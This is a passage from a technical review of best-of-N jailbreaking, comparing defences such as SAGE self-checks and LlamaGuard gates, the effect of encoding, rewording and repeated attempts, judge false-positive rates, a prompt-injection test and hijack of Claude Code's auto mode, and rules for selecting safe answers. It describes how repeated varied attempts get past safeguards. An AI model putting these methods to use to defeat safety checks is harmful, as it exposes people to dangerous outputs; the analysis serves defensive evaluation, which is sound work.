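Temperature zero also removes the randomness in answers, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted the fall in broken requests that occurred with no defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests broken fell by 73% under SAGE and by 14% without a defence, a difference of 59 percentage points. On the other three models, in the table's order, the differences were 76, 82 and 29 points. For SelfDefend, the differences on the four models were 25, −5, 8 and 2 points. The gap between the two defences is statistically clear on the three smaller models but not on the 70-billion-parameter one.

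Zhang and colleagues accept that SelfDefend's verdict was bound to hold steady, since its separate model ran at temperature zero throughout, but they argue that the size of SAGE's effect was not settled in advance. By their measure, randomness in the verdict helped the attacker between 1.9 and 6.8 times as much as randomness in the model's answers did.

They advise keeping screening separate from answering and making it deterministic. Results from a third defence, in which the protected model reviews its own finished answer in a separate step, support keeping screening separate. Removing randomness affected this defence less than it affected SAGE on all three models where they ran it. They did not measure how much a separate screen adds to delay, computing or refusals of harmless requests.

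In the table, the attacker broke 0 requests on Gemma and 1 on Qwen against SAGE at temperature zero, compared with 17 and 16 against SelfDefend. A service willing to run its model at temperature zero might do better to keep the self-check, which is also cheaper. But the attacker in this comparison never changed the text, and Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who did would break more requests.

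A self-check also helps only when the protected model acts on it. Under SAGE, Gemma and Qwen began with a refusal in 97% of attempts, and Llama-3.1-8B in 33%. The Llama model often wrote a long analysis of the request without declining it. Zhang and colleagues tested two changes to the self-check's instructions after predicting in writing that both would help. Both changes weakened the self-check on all four models, and one raised the number of requests for which an attack succeeded on Gemma from 8 to 64.

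### Why stopping 99.8% of attempts was not enough

In the Gemma results, the self-check mentioned earlier stopped 99.8% of attempts but failed at least once on 12 requests, while the gate stopped 95.6% and failed on 10. About 23 of 10,000 attempts succeeded against the self-check, or roughly two for each of the 12 requests. About 444 succeeded against the gate, but they were concentrated on its 10 requests, at roughly 44 each.

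The gate failed repeatedly on the same few requests, while the self-check failed rarely on each of a similar number. An attacker who needs one success per request gains nothing from the other 43, so the self-check protected no more requests than the gate, even with one-nineteenth as many failures. The difference between 12 and 10 requests is too small to rank the two defences.

Both percentages count all failed attempts, whatever the reason. The gate blocked 92.5% of attempts, and the model failed to give a harmful answer in another 3%. SAGE blocks nothing by itself, so its 99.8% measures how the model behaves after reading the self-check.

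Zhang and colleagues found the same mismatch in a defence that rewords the request several times and takes a vote. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, it cut the success rate of individual attempts by about a third. But against an attacker with 100 attempts, it stopped only two more requests in 100 from succeeding on Llama and four more on Qwen. It did this little despite an unrealistic advantage, because its internal judge received the harmful request without the encoding.

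### Encoding defeats the self-check, variation defeats the gate

Zhang and colleagues tested encoding and variation separately on Llama-3.1-8B to find out which makes an attack succeed. They sent requests plain or encoded, and either repeated one text 100 times or reworded it for each attempt. The gate was LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that reads only the request. The numbers are again counts of requests broken, out of 100.

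| Text sent | Self-check (SAGE) | Gate (LlamaGuard-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, repeated unchanged | 7 | 5 |
| Encoded, repeated unchanged | 67 | 13 |
| Plain, reworded each time | not tested | 52 |
| Encoded, reworded each time | 74 | 57 |

Encoding the request raised the attacker's total against the self-check from 7 to 67. Rewording it as well added only 7 more, which could be chance. Against the gate, rewording an encoded request raised the total from 13 to 57, while encoding a reworded one added 5, again within the range of chance. (The self-check's 67 here and 59 in the temperature table come from separate rounds. Zhang and colleagues corrected an inconsistency in the encoding between them and compare results only within a round.)

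The attack needed both the encoding and repetition. An encoded request sent once got past the self-check on 4.7% of attempts. Sending 100 copies of each request without the encoding succeeded for 7 requests, and sending 100 versions with random character changes succeeded for 3. Because the self-check's verdict was redrawn on each attempt, repetition gave the attacker 100 chances to get an encoded request through.

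The gate's verdicts illustrate the Nag Factor argument. When the gate received each request's encoded text 100 times, it passed every copy for 10 requests, no copies for 86 and some copies for only 4. It passed just 2.6% of the versions with random character changes, compared with 13.2% of the encoded copies, but it passed at least one such version for 53 requests, compared with 14 for the encoded text. The model then gave a harmful answer on 16 of those 53 requests and on 13 of the 14 encoded ones.

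A defender cannot work out how many real chances an attacker had by counting different texts. Rewording got at least one version past LlamaGuard-3 for 86 requests, compared with 53 for character changes. At a second gate, built around the classifier WildGuard, rewording succeeded for 67 requests and character changes for 93. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that rewording would do better at both gates, and they report that the prediction was wrong. The success of a change depends on whether it affects something that the particular classifier responds to.

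Zhang and colleagues built a filter to convert varied wordings of a request into one standard form before they were judged. It standardised characters, capital letters and spacing, but all 100 versions of each request were still different afterwards, because the filter undid only one of the three kinds of change in the attack. The attacker's success rate on a single attempt rose from 11.3% to 15.0%, apparently because the tidied text was easier for the protected model to process.

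They suggest stacking the two defences, since the gate works well against the repeated encoded text and the self-check works well against character changes. That is sensible, but encoded and reworded requests beat each defence on its own, and nobody knows yet how well the two together would stop them.

The totals also overstate the harm. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with specific, usable detail, the number of requests broken under the self-check fell from 67 to 24 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma.

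### Checking for copied attempts

These experiments almost went wrong in a way that matters for any best-of-N result. In an early version, the encoded attempts, made at temperature zero, were copies of one another. Reading the stored responses one at a time would never have revealed the duplication, because each response was genuine. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 stored experiments and found the fault in exactly those whose attack always produced the same text.

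To check whether repeated attempts produce different responses, Zhang and colleagues count the distinct responses to each request, divide by the number of attempts, and take the median over all requests. A score near 1 means that almost every response to a request was typically different. Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which would score 0.08. After Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and reran everything, their main experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

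A low score does not always indicate a problem, because a gate that blocks every attempt returns the same stock refusal each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a reason to investigate. A high score is not conclusive either, because a model can phrase the same firm refusal in 100 different ways without bringing the attacker any closer to an answer.

### Repeating old attacks does not test for new ones

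A test can also include a lot of randomness but leave out the attacker's most important source of variation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, to try prompt injections against it. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

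Running a scenario ten times samples the randomness in the agent's behaviour and in the classifier's verdicts, but it doesn't test new attacks. The attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not changed afterwards. They rarely worked on the newer models even with auto mode off, when the average success rate was 0.09%, or about 1 attempt in 1,100. With so few successes to prevent, the test gave little evidence of how much auto mode adds. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable safeguard on, so they weren't weak in general.

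The 720 attempts are also weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts would be, because the ten runs of each scenario are closely related. With independent attempts, zero successes would make a true success rate above about 0.4% unlikely. But zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios being breakable. Neither figure applies to other kinds of attack.

Within weeks, in late August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a new attack of this kind on Opus 5 in auto mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports five runs of each of three variants, with success rates between 60% and 80%. Each variant therefore succeeded only three or four times, and Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. The rates also cover only the finished attack, not any ideas that failed during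 its development, so they don't measure the chance that a determined attacker finds a working attack.

The two results are consistent. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, added a correction after a reader pointed out that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection. The model never followed malicious instructions from a web page. The agent took reasonable steps of its own, and its surroundings made the result harmful. The 72 scenarios were a good measure of resistance to known attacks of one kind, but a company can't assume the 0.00% rate will hold for attacks that nobody has written yet.

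Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and also reports a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. That number is more useful to a defender than the zero, because Apollo was looking for failures. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and was not a security guarantee. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running such agents in an isolated environment, which limits the damage whatever the classifier decides.

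### Which randomness to remove

A service that wants to give repeat attackers fewer chances has several options, and they protect against different things.

Fixing the seed or the temperature makes the model give the same answer to the same text, apart from any remaining server noise. This stops attackers who simply resend a prompt but does little against those who reword it. It also removes the variety ordinary users may want when they ask for a second version of something, which is a large drawback for a defense that works mainly against the simplest attack.

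Storing verdicts takes fewer resources. Suppose a checker with random verdicts judges a harmful request correctly 99% of the time, and the service stores every refusal and applies it to later copies of the same text. An attacker can then get past the checker only if the first verdict is wrong, so 100 identical attempts have a 1% chance of getting past it instead of 63%. The model's answers can stay as random as before. The weak point is the matching, because small changes easily defeat a search for exact copies, as the failed filter shows. Matching by meaning would catch more, but it needs a classifier to decide which requests mean the same thing, and that classifier would make its own errors. The service would also repeat any mistaken refusal, both for the original request and for every harmless request it matched to it.

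Separating the safety verdict from the answering step, as SelfDefend does, has the best experimental support, at least on small models. It works best when the check reads the request. At ordinary temperatures, the model writes a new answer on every attempt, so over 100 attempts even a deterministic check on the answers has to judge 100 different texts. The attacker succeeds if the check lets one harmful answer through.

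The remaining option is to keep some randomness but hide it and limit it. In the purification experiments, alternating among three noise patterns protected as well as full randomness against the optimising attacker. With only three patterns, someone who repeats one input can get at most three different verdicts. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, three independent verdicts will all be correct 97% of the time, while 100 will all be correct only 37% of the time. A service could also compute the noise from the text itself with a secret key, so that each text always gets the same verdict but outsiders can't predict it. But every change of wording would then produce new noise and another chance of a mistake. The case for these methods rests on arithmetic and on experiments with small images, so a company would need to test them on language models before relying on them.

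### Is a fixed boundary easier to search?

The main objection to fixed verdicts is that they give the attacker reliable feedback. If the same text always gets the same verdict, an attacker can change one thing at a time, see what makes the difference and work towards a version that passes. Random verdicts make this feedback less reliable. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that randomness helps against attackers who can only send queries, and they aim their own recommendation at defences whose workings the attacker knows. The recommendation therefore doesn't automatically apply to hosted services, whose customers can only send queries. The Nag Factor does apply there, because it requires only the ability to ask again.

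Randomness does make it harder for an attacker to tell which wording of a request works better. Suppose one wording gets through 1% of the time and another 2%. By ordinary statistical standards, an attacker would need more than 2,000 attempts at each to be reasonably sure which is better. But even the worse wording would get through about 20 times in 2,000 attempts, so an attacker who wants one harmful answer would have stopped long before then. Randomness therefore mainly hinders someone who needs a dependable method, for example to get through a long series of questions, and it helps someone who needs a single success.

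Zhang and colleagues' results give the objection some support. An attack using 100 reworded and encoded attempts succeeded on 57% of requests against a gate with nearly fixed verdicts, and on 74% against a self-check that generated a new verdict each time. The two defences differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of randomness, but the results don't suggest that a random verdict protects against varied wording.

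Defenders can also search a fixed boundary for errors. Lucas and colleagues propose a brute-force test that checks the inputs around an original image for regions the classifier gets wrong. When verdicts are fixed, each input needs only one check, and any error found will still be there when developers try to fix it. When verdicts are random, the test may miss errors by chance. However, whoever searches more thoroughly has the advantage, and an attacker needs to find only one error while the company has to find them all.

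## Telling a real success from a false one

Retrying helps only someone who can recognise a success, and both researchers and attackers can misjudge whether an attempt succeeded. A researcher's judge sometimes counts a failure as a success, which inflates the measured success rate. An attacker who lacks the knowledge to check an answer may get past every safeguard and still gain nothing useful.

### How a judge's errors add up

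Suppose an attack never works, and the judge wrongly counts each failed attempt as a success with probability f, its false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, the formula for real successes applies with f in place of p, and the chance that the attack appears to succeed at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

At f = 0.1%, a useless attack appears to succeed within 1,000 attempts on about 63% of requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with f = 1%, where 50 attempts produce a false success on 39.5% of requests.

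When some attempts succeed, the reliability of a reported success depends on how p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, compares with f, the chance that the judge reports a failed attempt as a success. If the judge recognises every real success, the first one it reports is genuine with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). At p = f = 0.1%, about half of these first reports are false. If a better defence cuts p to 0.01% and f stays the same, about ten in eleven are false. Extra attempts make it more likely that the judge reports a success, but they don't make the first report more likely to be genuine.

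*Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. In the paper's calculation, the scorer is only three times as likely to report a success when an attack works as when it fails. If 5% of attempts succeed, about six in seven reported successes are false.

Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads one quoted refusal will misread others like it. If the errors cluster on certain requests, false successes spread more slowly than the formula predicts. But if a judge has some minimum error rate on every request, then every request has a minimum chance of appearing to succeed, and that alone could produce an exponential turn like the one Halder and colleagues reported.

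### How often judges err

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges from jailbreak research with human labels on two sets of answers. The most accurate judge had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%, roughly 40 to 60 times the 0.1% in the example above. If errors were independent, a 3.9% rate would make a useless attack appear to succeed on 98% of requests within 100 attempts. The set with the 3.9% rate contained no plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Most real tests contain many, so their false-positive rates should be lower.

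A stricter judge produces fewer false positives but misses more real successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, counted an attempt as successful only if it passed three automated checks of whether the answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. On 600 attempts labelled by people, the combined judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of real successes.

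This trade suits repeated attempts because more attempts can make up for missed successes, while false positives keep accumulating. Missing 23.6% of successes has the same effect as multiplying p by 0.764, so an evaluator needs about 31% more attempts to measure the same success rate. More attempts don't help if the judge always misses successes on a particular request. Timm and colleagues' judge missed 33% of real successes in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity.

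*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding model judges can make a panel more likely to accept wrong answers if the judges share blind spots. Suppose each of three judges independently has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. A majority accepts it 65% of the time, while all three accept it only 22% of the time. Requiring all the judges to agree is safer than taking a majority vote, although the three checks at FAR.AI all used the same model and probably shared some errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often, so evaluators need to remeasure a judge's error rate when the target model changes.

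### Manual review and stricter stopping rules

Having a person read every reported success, as Hughes and colleagues did, removes false successes from the count, but the count can then be too low. If the attack stops at a reported success that a reviewer later rejects, the request counts as a failure, even though a later attempt might have worked. Hughes and colleagues say this is why success on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appears to plateau at large N.

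To reduce early stops, they let the attack end only on a response that was longer than 50 words and differed from the request by more than eight words. They also excluded responses with phrases that showed the model was trying to decode the altered text instead of answering it. These rules filter out short answers and restatements, but they don't filter out long, confident answers that are wrong.

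They also suggest resuming the attack where a false success stopped it. This fixes the bias but gives reviewers more to read. For an attack that never works, a judge with f = 0.1% would produce about ten false successes per request in 10,000 attempts, or about 1,600 across their 159 requests. At f = 3.9%, reviewers would have to read about 62,000 false successes.

An evaluator can also require repeated success. Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 jailbreaks in three stages, starting with small tests, and ran the full set of requests only on the jailbreaks that passed. A jailbreak counted only if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemistry. With 72 requests per area, it needed at least 55 successes, while a false-positive rate of 2.3% would produce about two false successes. This method works well for finding dependable jailbreaks, but it can't measure an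 attack that needs only one lucky success.

### One experiment, four success rates

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters when an attacker repeats a request without changing its wording. They sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, old open model. They sampled 100 answers to each request at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

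| How they judged the answers | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring refusal, specificity and persuasiveness | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automated methods had given this model a success rate of 0%. So even by the lowest estimate, repetition exposed failures that a single test had missed. The 100% result mainly shows that looking for refusal phrases is a weak check, since some answers without them were incoherent text containing words related to the request. A check that wrongly accepts 5% of failed answers will report a success on more than 99% of requests within 100 attempts.

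The main part of the study tested eight attacks on three small models, and the choice of judge also changed which attack looked best. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of any attack (96.0%) when judged by refusal wording, but the lowest (2.7%) when judged by the model judge. For one of the tested models, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review only translated the request back into English.

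The 42% is rough because the reviewer used subjective criteria. It differs from the model judge's 50% by only four requests. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the model judge against independent human labels or repeat the whole experiment. A stricter definition of harm can also lower the total considerably, as it did for Zhang and colleagues.

### When the attacker cannot check the answer

Even a perfect count of harmful answers doesn't show how many would work. Let c be the probability that an answer that gets past the safeguards is correct. An attacker who can test answers keeps going until one works, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − pc)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows. An attacker who can't test them stops at the first plausible answer and has a correct one with probability

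c × [1 − (1 − p)^N],

which never exceeds c. If half of the plausible answers are wrong, no number of retries raises the chance above 50%. If a task needs eight correct answers and the errors are independent, the limit is c^8, which is 43% when c is 90% and 0.4% when c is 50%.

Attackers can reliably tell whether they have succeeded only for some kinds of request. They can judge a harassing letter by reading it and test code by running it. But the only full test of a long chemical or biological procedure may be to carry it out, which takes time and materials and risks injury or discovery. If the procedure fails, the attacker may not be able to tell which step was wrong.

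Software tests are quick but imperfect. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to find security flaws. Of 190 suspected flaws that had survived a model's review, automated tests confirmed 144 and failed to reproduce 13. The other 33 tests were inconclusive, were blocked or ended in an error. Flaws that depend on precise timing were especially hard to reproduce. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program, also let some incorrect programs through. An attacker can judge results well with such tests, but will still get some false positives.

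### Choosing without a correct answer to compare against

An attacker who can't test an answer can still compare several or ask another model which is best. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) measured how well this works against a model trained to mislead. The attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and has edited them to stop it refusing. Russinovich had trained the model so that, after such an edit, it would tend to answer dangerous requests fluently but get a critical detail wrong.

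The selection experiment gave the attacker four answers to each prompt. The attacker could take a single answer, choose the one that agreed most with the others, or ask GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to choose. The chosen answer counted as a success if a judge found no fatal flaw in it, which is a lower standard than being fully correct. On the defended Qwen3-14B, none of these methods succeeded on more than 18% of prompts, and choosing by agreement did no better than taking a single answer.

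Even a perfect selector, which always found an answer without a fatal flaw if there was one, succeeded on only 16% to 27% of prompts with the defended model. It succeeded on 78% to 98% with undefended models. Most sets of four answers from the defended model contained no sound answer, so better selection could not have helped much. The defence was weaker in an earlier version of a much larger model, where GPT-4.1's choices succeeded about half as often as without the defence.

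A consensus attack, which combined details from up to 64 answers, did better than choosing one whole answer. The attack works when correct details recur across answers and the errors differ. It produced a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 prompts on the defended Qwen3-14B and for 15 of 24 on the defended Qwen3.5-27B, so extra samples can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. The result doesn't carry over directly to hosted models, because someone who holds the weights can draw samples without a service's rate limits or monitoring.

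### Are jailbroken answers less accurate?

A jailbreak may make an ordinary model's answers worse, even though the model doesn't deliberately falsify them. This is hard to measure on harmful requests because grading the answers takes expertise. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, then applied eight jailbreaks and graded the answers. They define the "jailbreak tax" as the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, counting only the questions it answers.

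The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak. How often a jailbreak got past refusals did not predict how accurate the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of disguised maths questions, yet jailbreaking cut accuracy by up to 26%. Larger Llama 3.1 models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

Newer evidence suggests that the loss does shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic of 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%, partly because stronger models are better at decoding disguised requests. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under an attack that optimised its text against the deployed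 safeguards. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety arguments for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks making answers much worse.

That recommendation is sound, but the 7.7% may be too low for long technical tasks. The questions were multiple choice, and accuracy generally fell more on those that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak and question set, which they identified using the correct answers. An attacker without the answers might choose a worse strategy. Neither group tested the random text variations used in best-of-N attacks, so these results don't show how much accuracy those attacks lose.

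Small losses in accuracy still matter over a series of questions. If a model is right 90% of the time, a 7.7% relative loss lowers this to 83%, and the chance that eight independent answers are all correct falls from 43% to 23%. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same relative loss leaves the chance of eight correct answers at 49%. Much of the protection against an attacker who can't check answers comes from the model's own mistakes, so this protection weakens as models become more accurate.

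## Choosing the safest of many answers

A service that draws several answers in private has to decide which one to release, if any. Researchers have studied five main rules:

- Release the answer with the best safety score out of n.
- Draw answers one at a time and release the first that passes a check.
- Draw n answers and refuse the request if the checker flags any of them.
- Take a vote, either among the answers or among the verdicts on them.
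- Release an answer only if several different models would have been likely to write it.

Choosing the answer with the best score and resampling until an answer passes are both ways to find a safe answer to a request that may be harmful. Refusing when any answer is flagged treats one bad answer as evidence that the request is harmful. This difference matters a great deal when the checker makes mistakes.

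### A perfect checker

If each answer to a request is independently harmful with probability u, all n answers are harmful with probability u^n, and even a perfect checker then has no safe answer to choose. If a jailbreak makes 90% of answers harmful, a set of five contains no safe answer 59% of the time, and the service needs 44 answers to bring this below 1%. If the jailbreak makes half of the answers harmful, seven are enough.

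A service with a perfect checker could also draw one answer and refuse if it was harmful. It would never release a harmful answer, so drawing more answers would only reduce refusals. A meaningful test of these rules therefore needs an imperfect checker.

### A checker that makes mistakes

Let the checker miss a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flag a share f of safe ones. A single draw is harmful and passes with probability um, and is safe and passes with probability (1 − u)(1 − f). If the service redraws until something passes, the released answer is harmful with probability

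um / (um + (1 − u)(1 − f)).

The number of draws does not appear in this expression. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the exact result for a service that stops after n draws. Restated for harm, the chance of releasing a harmful answer is the fraction above multiplied by

1 − (1 − um − (1 − u)(1 − f))^n,

which is the chance that at least one draw passes. More draws make a release more likely but do nothing to make the released answer safer.

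Suppose u = 90%, m = 5% and f = 2%, with independent errors. If the service draws one answer and refuses when it is flagged, 4.5% of attempts release a harmful answer. If it redraws until an answer passes, 31% do. The service needs seven draws on average to get a pass, and each draw carries the same 4.5% risk as a fresh attempt under the single-draw rule, so the service is in effect retrying for the attacker at its own expense.

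The same checker works well on ordinary traffic. When it passes an answer, the odds that the answer is harmful fall by a factor of (1 − f)/m, which is about 20 here. If 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, about 1 in 20,000 released answers will be. If a jailbreak makes 99% of answers harmful, 83% of released answers will be. A low rate of harmful releases across all traffic is therefore weak evidence that the rule works under attack.

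The table compares several rules using the same illustrative figures. If five draws produce too few flags to trigger a refusal, the service releases one of the passing answers at random. The last column assumes that every answer to a harmless request is safe.

| Rule | Harm released per attempt | Harm released within 100 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, refuse on a flag | 4.5% | 99% | 2% |
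| Up to five draws, release the first pass | 17% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |
| Redraw until one passes | 31% | over 99.9% | none |
| Five draws, refuse on three or more flags | 0.7% | 52% | under 0.01% |
| Five draws, refuse on any flag | 0.002% | 0.2% | 10% |

Refusing whenever any answer is flagged almost eliminates harm, but it also refuses 10% of harmless requests, which few companies would accept. Anthropic's 2025 gates raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Refusing only when most of the answers are flagged reduces both harm and refusals compared with drawing a single answer, with no apparent downside.

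The any-flag rule also helps less when the jailbreak rarely works. If only 5% of answers to a request are harmful, one draw releases a harmful answer on 0.25% of attempts, and five draws under the any-flag rule still release one on 0.19%. The reduction is small because the other four answers are usually safe and so are unlikely to be flagged. The rule therefore does little to stop an attacker who has a weak jailbreak and can make many attempts.

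### When the mistakes are shared

The gains from five draws depend on the checker's five verdicts being independent. Suppose instead that the checker misses every harmful answer to 5% of harmful requests and catches every harmful answer to the rest. Its average miss rate is still 5%. Every rule in the table then releases a harmful answer on about 90% of attempts at the requests the checker misses, and never on the others. All five rules therefore release a harmful answer on about 4.5% of attempts overall, and an attacker with 100 attempts per request succeeds on about 5% of requests.

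This is better than 31% for the rule that redraws until something passes, but far worse than 0.002% for the any-flag rule. Under the any-flag rule, the service may also still refuse 10% of harmless requests if the false flags remain independent. An evaluator who knows only the average miss rate cannot tell which of these situations applies.

Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between, but there is good evidence that they share mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that at least six of eight judge models accepted a third of them. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four combinations of three models. The combinations were not reliably safer than their safest member, and all three models agreed in many of the high-risk errors.

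The miss rate also changes with the attack. In the seven-layer experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a guard classifier cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier.

Attempts to reduce false flags can also raise the miss rate. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier for model answers that was retrained after its developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. Retraining halved its false flags but made it miss 17 percentage points more of the harmful answers. In the example above, a change of that size would raise m from 5% to 22% and lower f from 2% to 1%. Redrawing until something passes would then release harm 67% of the time instead of 31%. The trade-off was partly avoidable, because the developers had added no matching harmful examples and the classifier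 apparently learned to treat whole topics as safe.

### Searching harder for a safe answer

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, tested best-of-n selection as a defence for Llama 3 8B. Their attacker could supply the opening words of the model's answer. This is effective because refusals depend heavily on the first few words. A small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored the candidate answers. Selection cut attack success from 89.7% to 58.2% on one set of harmful requests and from 66.0% to 28.5% on another.

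Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did worse than best-of-n selection with the same amount of computing. Both build answers piece by piece and use scores to decide which partial answers to extend. On the first set of requests, attacks still succeeded 75.8% of the time with beam search and 79.4% with Monte Carlo tree search. Both methods repeatedly run the scorer on incomplete answers, which takes computing that best-of-n selection uses to generate more answers.

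Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single call. A search using this scorer reduced attack success to 40.9% and 17.5% on the two sets. The search needed roughly a third as much computing as the best alternative to reach an attack success rate of about 40%.

This is a gain in efficiency, but the returns diminish quickly. When Qiu and colleagues widened the search from 1 partial answer to 64, attack success fell from 82.7% to 33.6%, a relative drop of about 14% with each doubling. At that pace, getting to 1% would take more than 20 further doublings. If the defense's remaining failures vary from one attempt to the next, an attacker who keeps trying would also regain much of the lost success rate.

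The test limited answers to 32 tokens, which is too short to catch many answers that begin safely and turn harmful later. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists, among the errors its developers had to correct, answers that first refuse and then comply. A defender who scores only the beginning of each answer could select one of these.

### How selection can favour a score's mistakes

A safety score is an estimate, so the highest-scoring answer out of many may be unusually safe, or its score may be much too high. As the number of answers, n, grows, scoring errors can affect which answer is chosen more than actual safety does.

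Suppose 10% of the answers to a jailbroken request are safe, and 0.5% are harmful in a way that the scorer rates above every safe answer. The other 89.5% are harmful and score poorly. The best-scoring answer is harmful if the draws include a misrated answer or no safe answer at all, which happens with probability

1 − 0.995^n + 0.895^n.

The chance that the service returns an unsafe answer is 90% with one draw, 18% with 30, 39% with 100 and 92% with 500. The risk falls up to about 30 draws because the service becomes much more likely to have a safe answer to choose. After that it nearly always has one, and further draws mostly add chances for a misrated unsafe answer to be chosen instead.

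*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves a general version of this result. As n grows, the accuracy of best-score selection approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct. That share can be much higher or much lower than the scorer's average accuracy. On one set of math problems, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by model judges. On difficult science questions, selection with the same kind of score was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for selection with a single judge's verdict.

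Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied a common two-step design in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. A safety filter removes answers it classifies as unsafe, then a reward model, trained to predict answer quality, picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. They call it "safety hacking" when an unsafe answer passes the filter and is released.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model generated 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 8B filtered them. A separate classifier from HarmBench labelled which answers were actually unsafe. When a reward model called Beaver ranked the answers that passed the filter, the unsafe share of released answers rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. When another reward model, Skywork, ranked them, the share fell to 6.8%. The candidates, filter and safety labels were identical, so the difference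 came entirely from the rankings.

At 256 draws, every answer that passed the filter was unsafe in only 1.6% of releases. In most failures, a safe answer passed but an unsafe one outscored it. This happened in 11.7% of releases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, so the comparison between reward models is more reliable than the absolute rates.

Wachi and colleagues also show that, in theory, drawing more answers can make an unsafe release more likely. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, n draws release an unsafe answer with probability at least 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% at 100 draws. The same formula gives a best-of-N attacker's chance of success, but here the defender makes the attempts. In a simulation where unsafe answers that passed the filter made up 1% of draws, their share of releases rose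 from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192.

A service can avoid this amplification by choosing at random among the answers that pass, but it then gives up any improvement in quality. Wachi and colleagues propose a compromise that limits how far selection may depart from a random choice. Let κ be the unsafe share of passing answers, and let C measure how strongly selection concentrates on particular answers, with C = 1 for a random choice. The probability of an unsafe release then differs from κ by at most

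√((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)).

With κ = 1% and C = 2, it cannot exceed about 11%, however many answers the service draws. That guarantee is useful against the worst case, but the compromise does not always do better. With Skywork, it released unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest-scoring answer.

### When to stop drawing

The idea that a defender should draw only a few answers predates these safety experiments. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, from Princeton University, studied programs that language models wrote in 2024. The study drew programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then checked that program against a more thorough set. It scored each correct program as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that had passed the standard tests.

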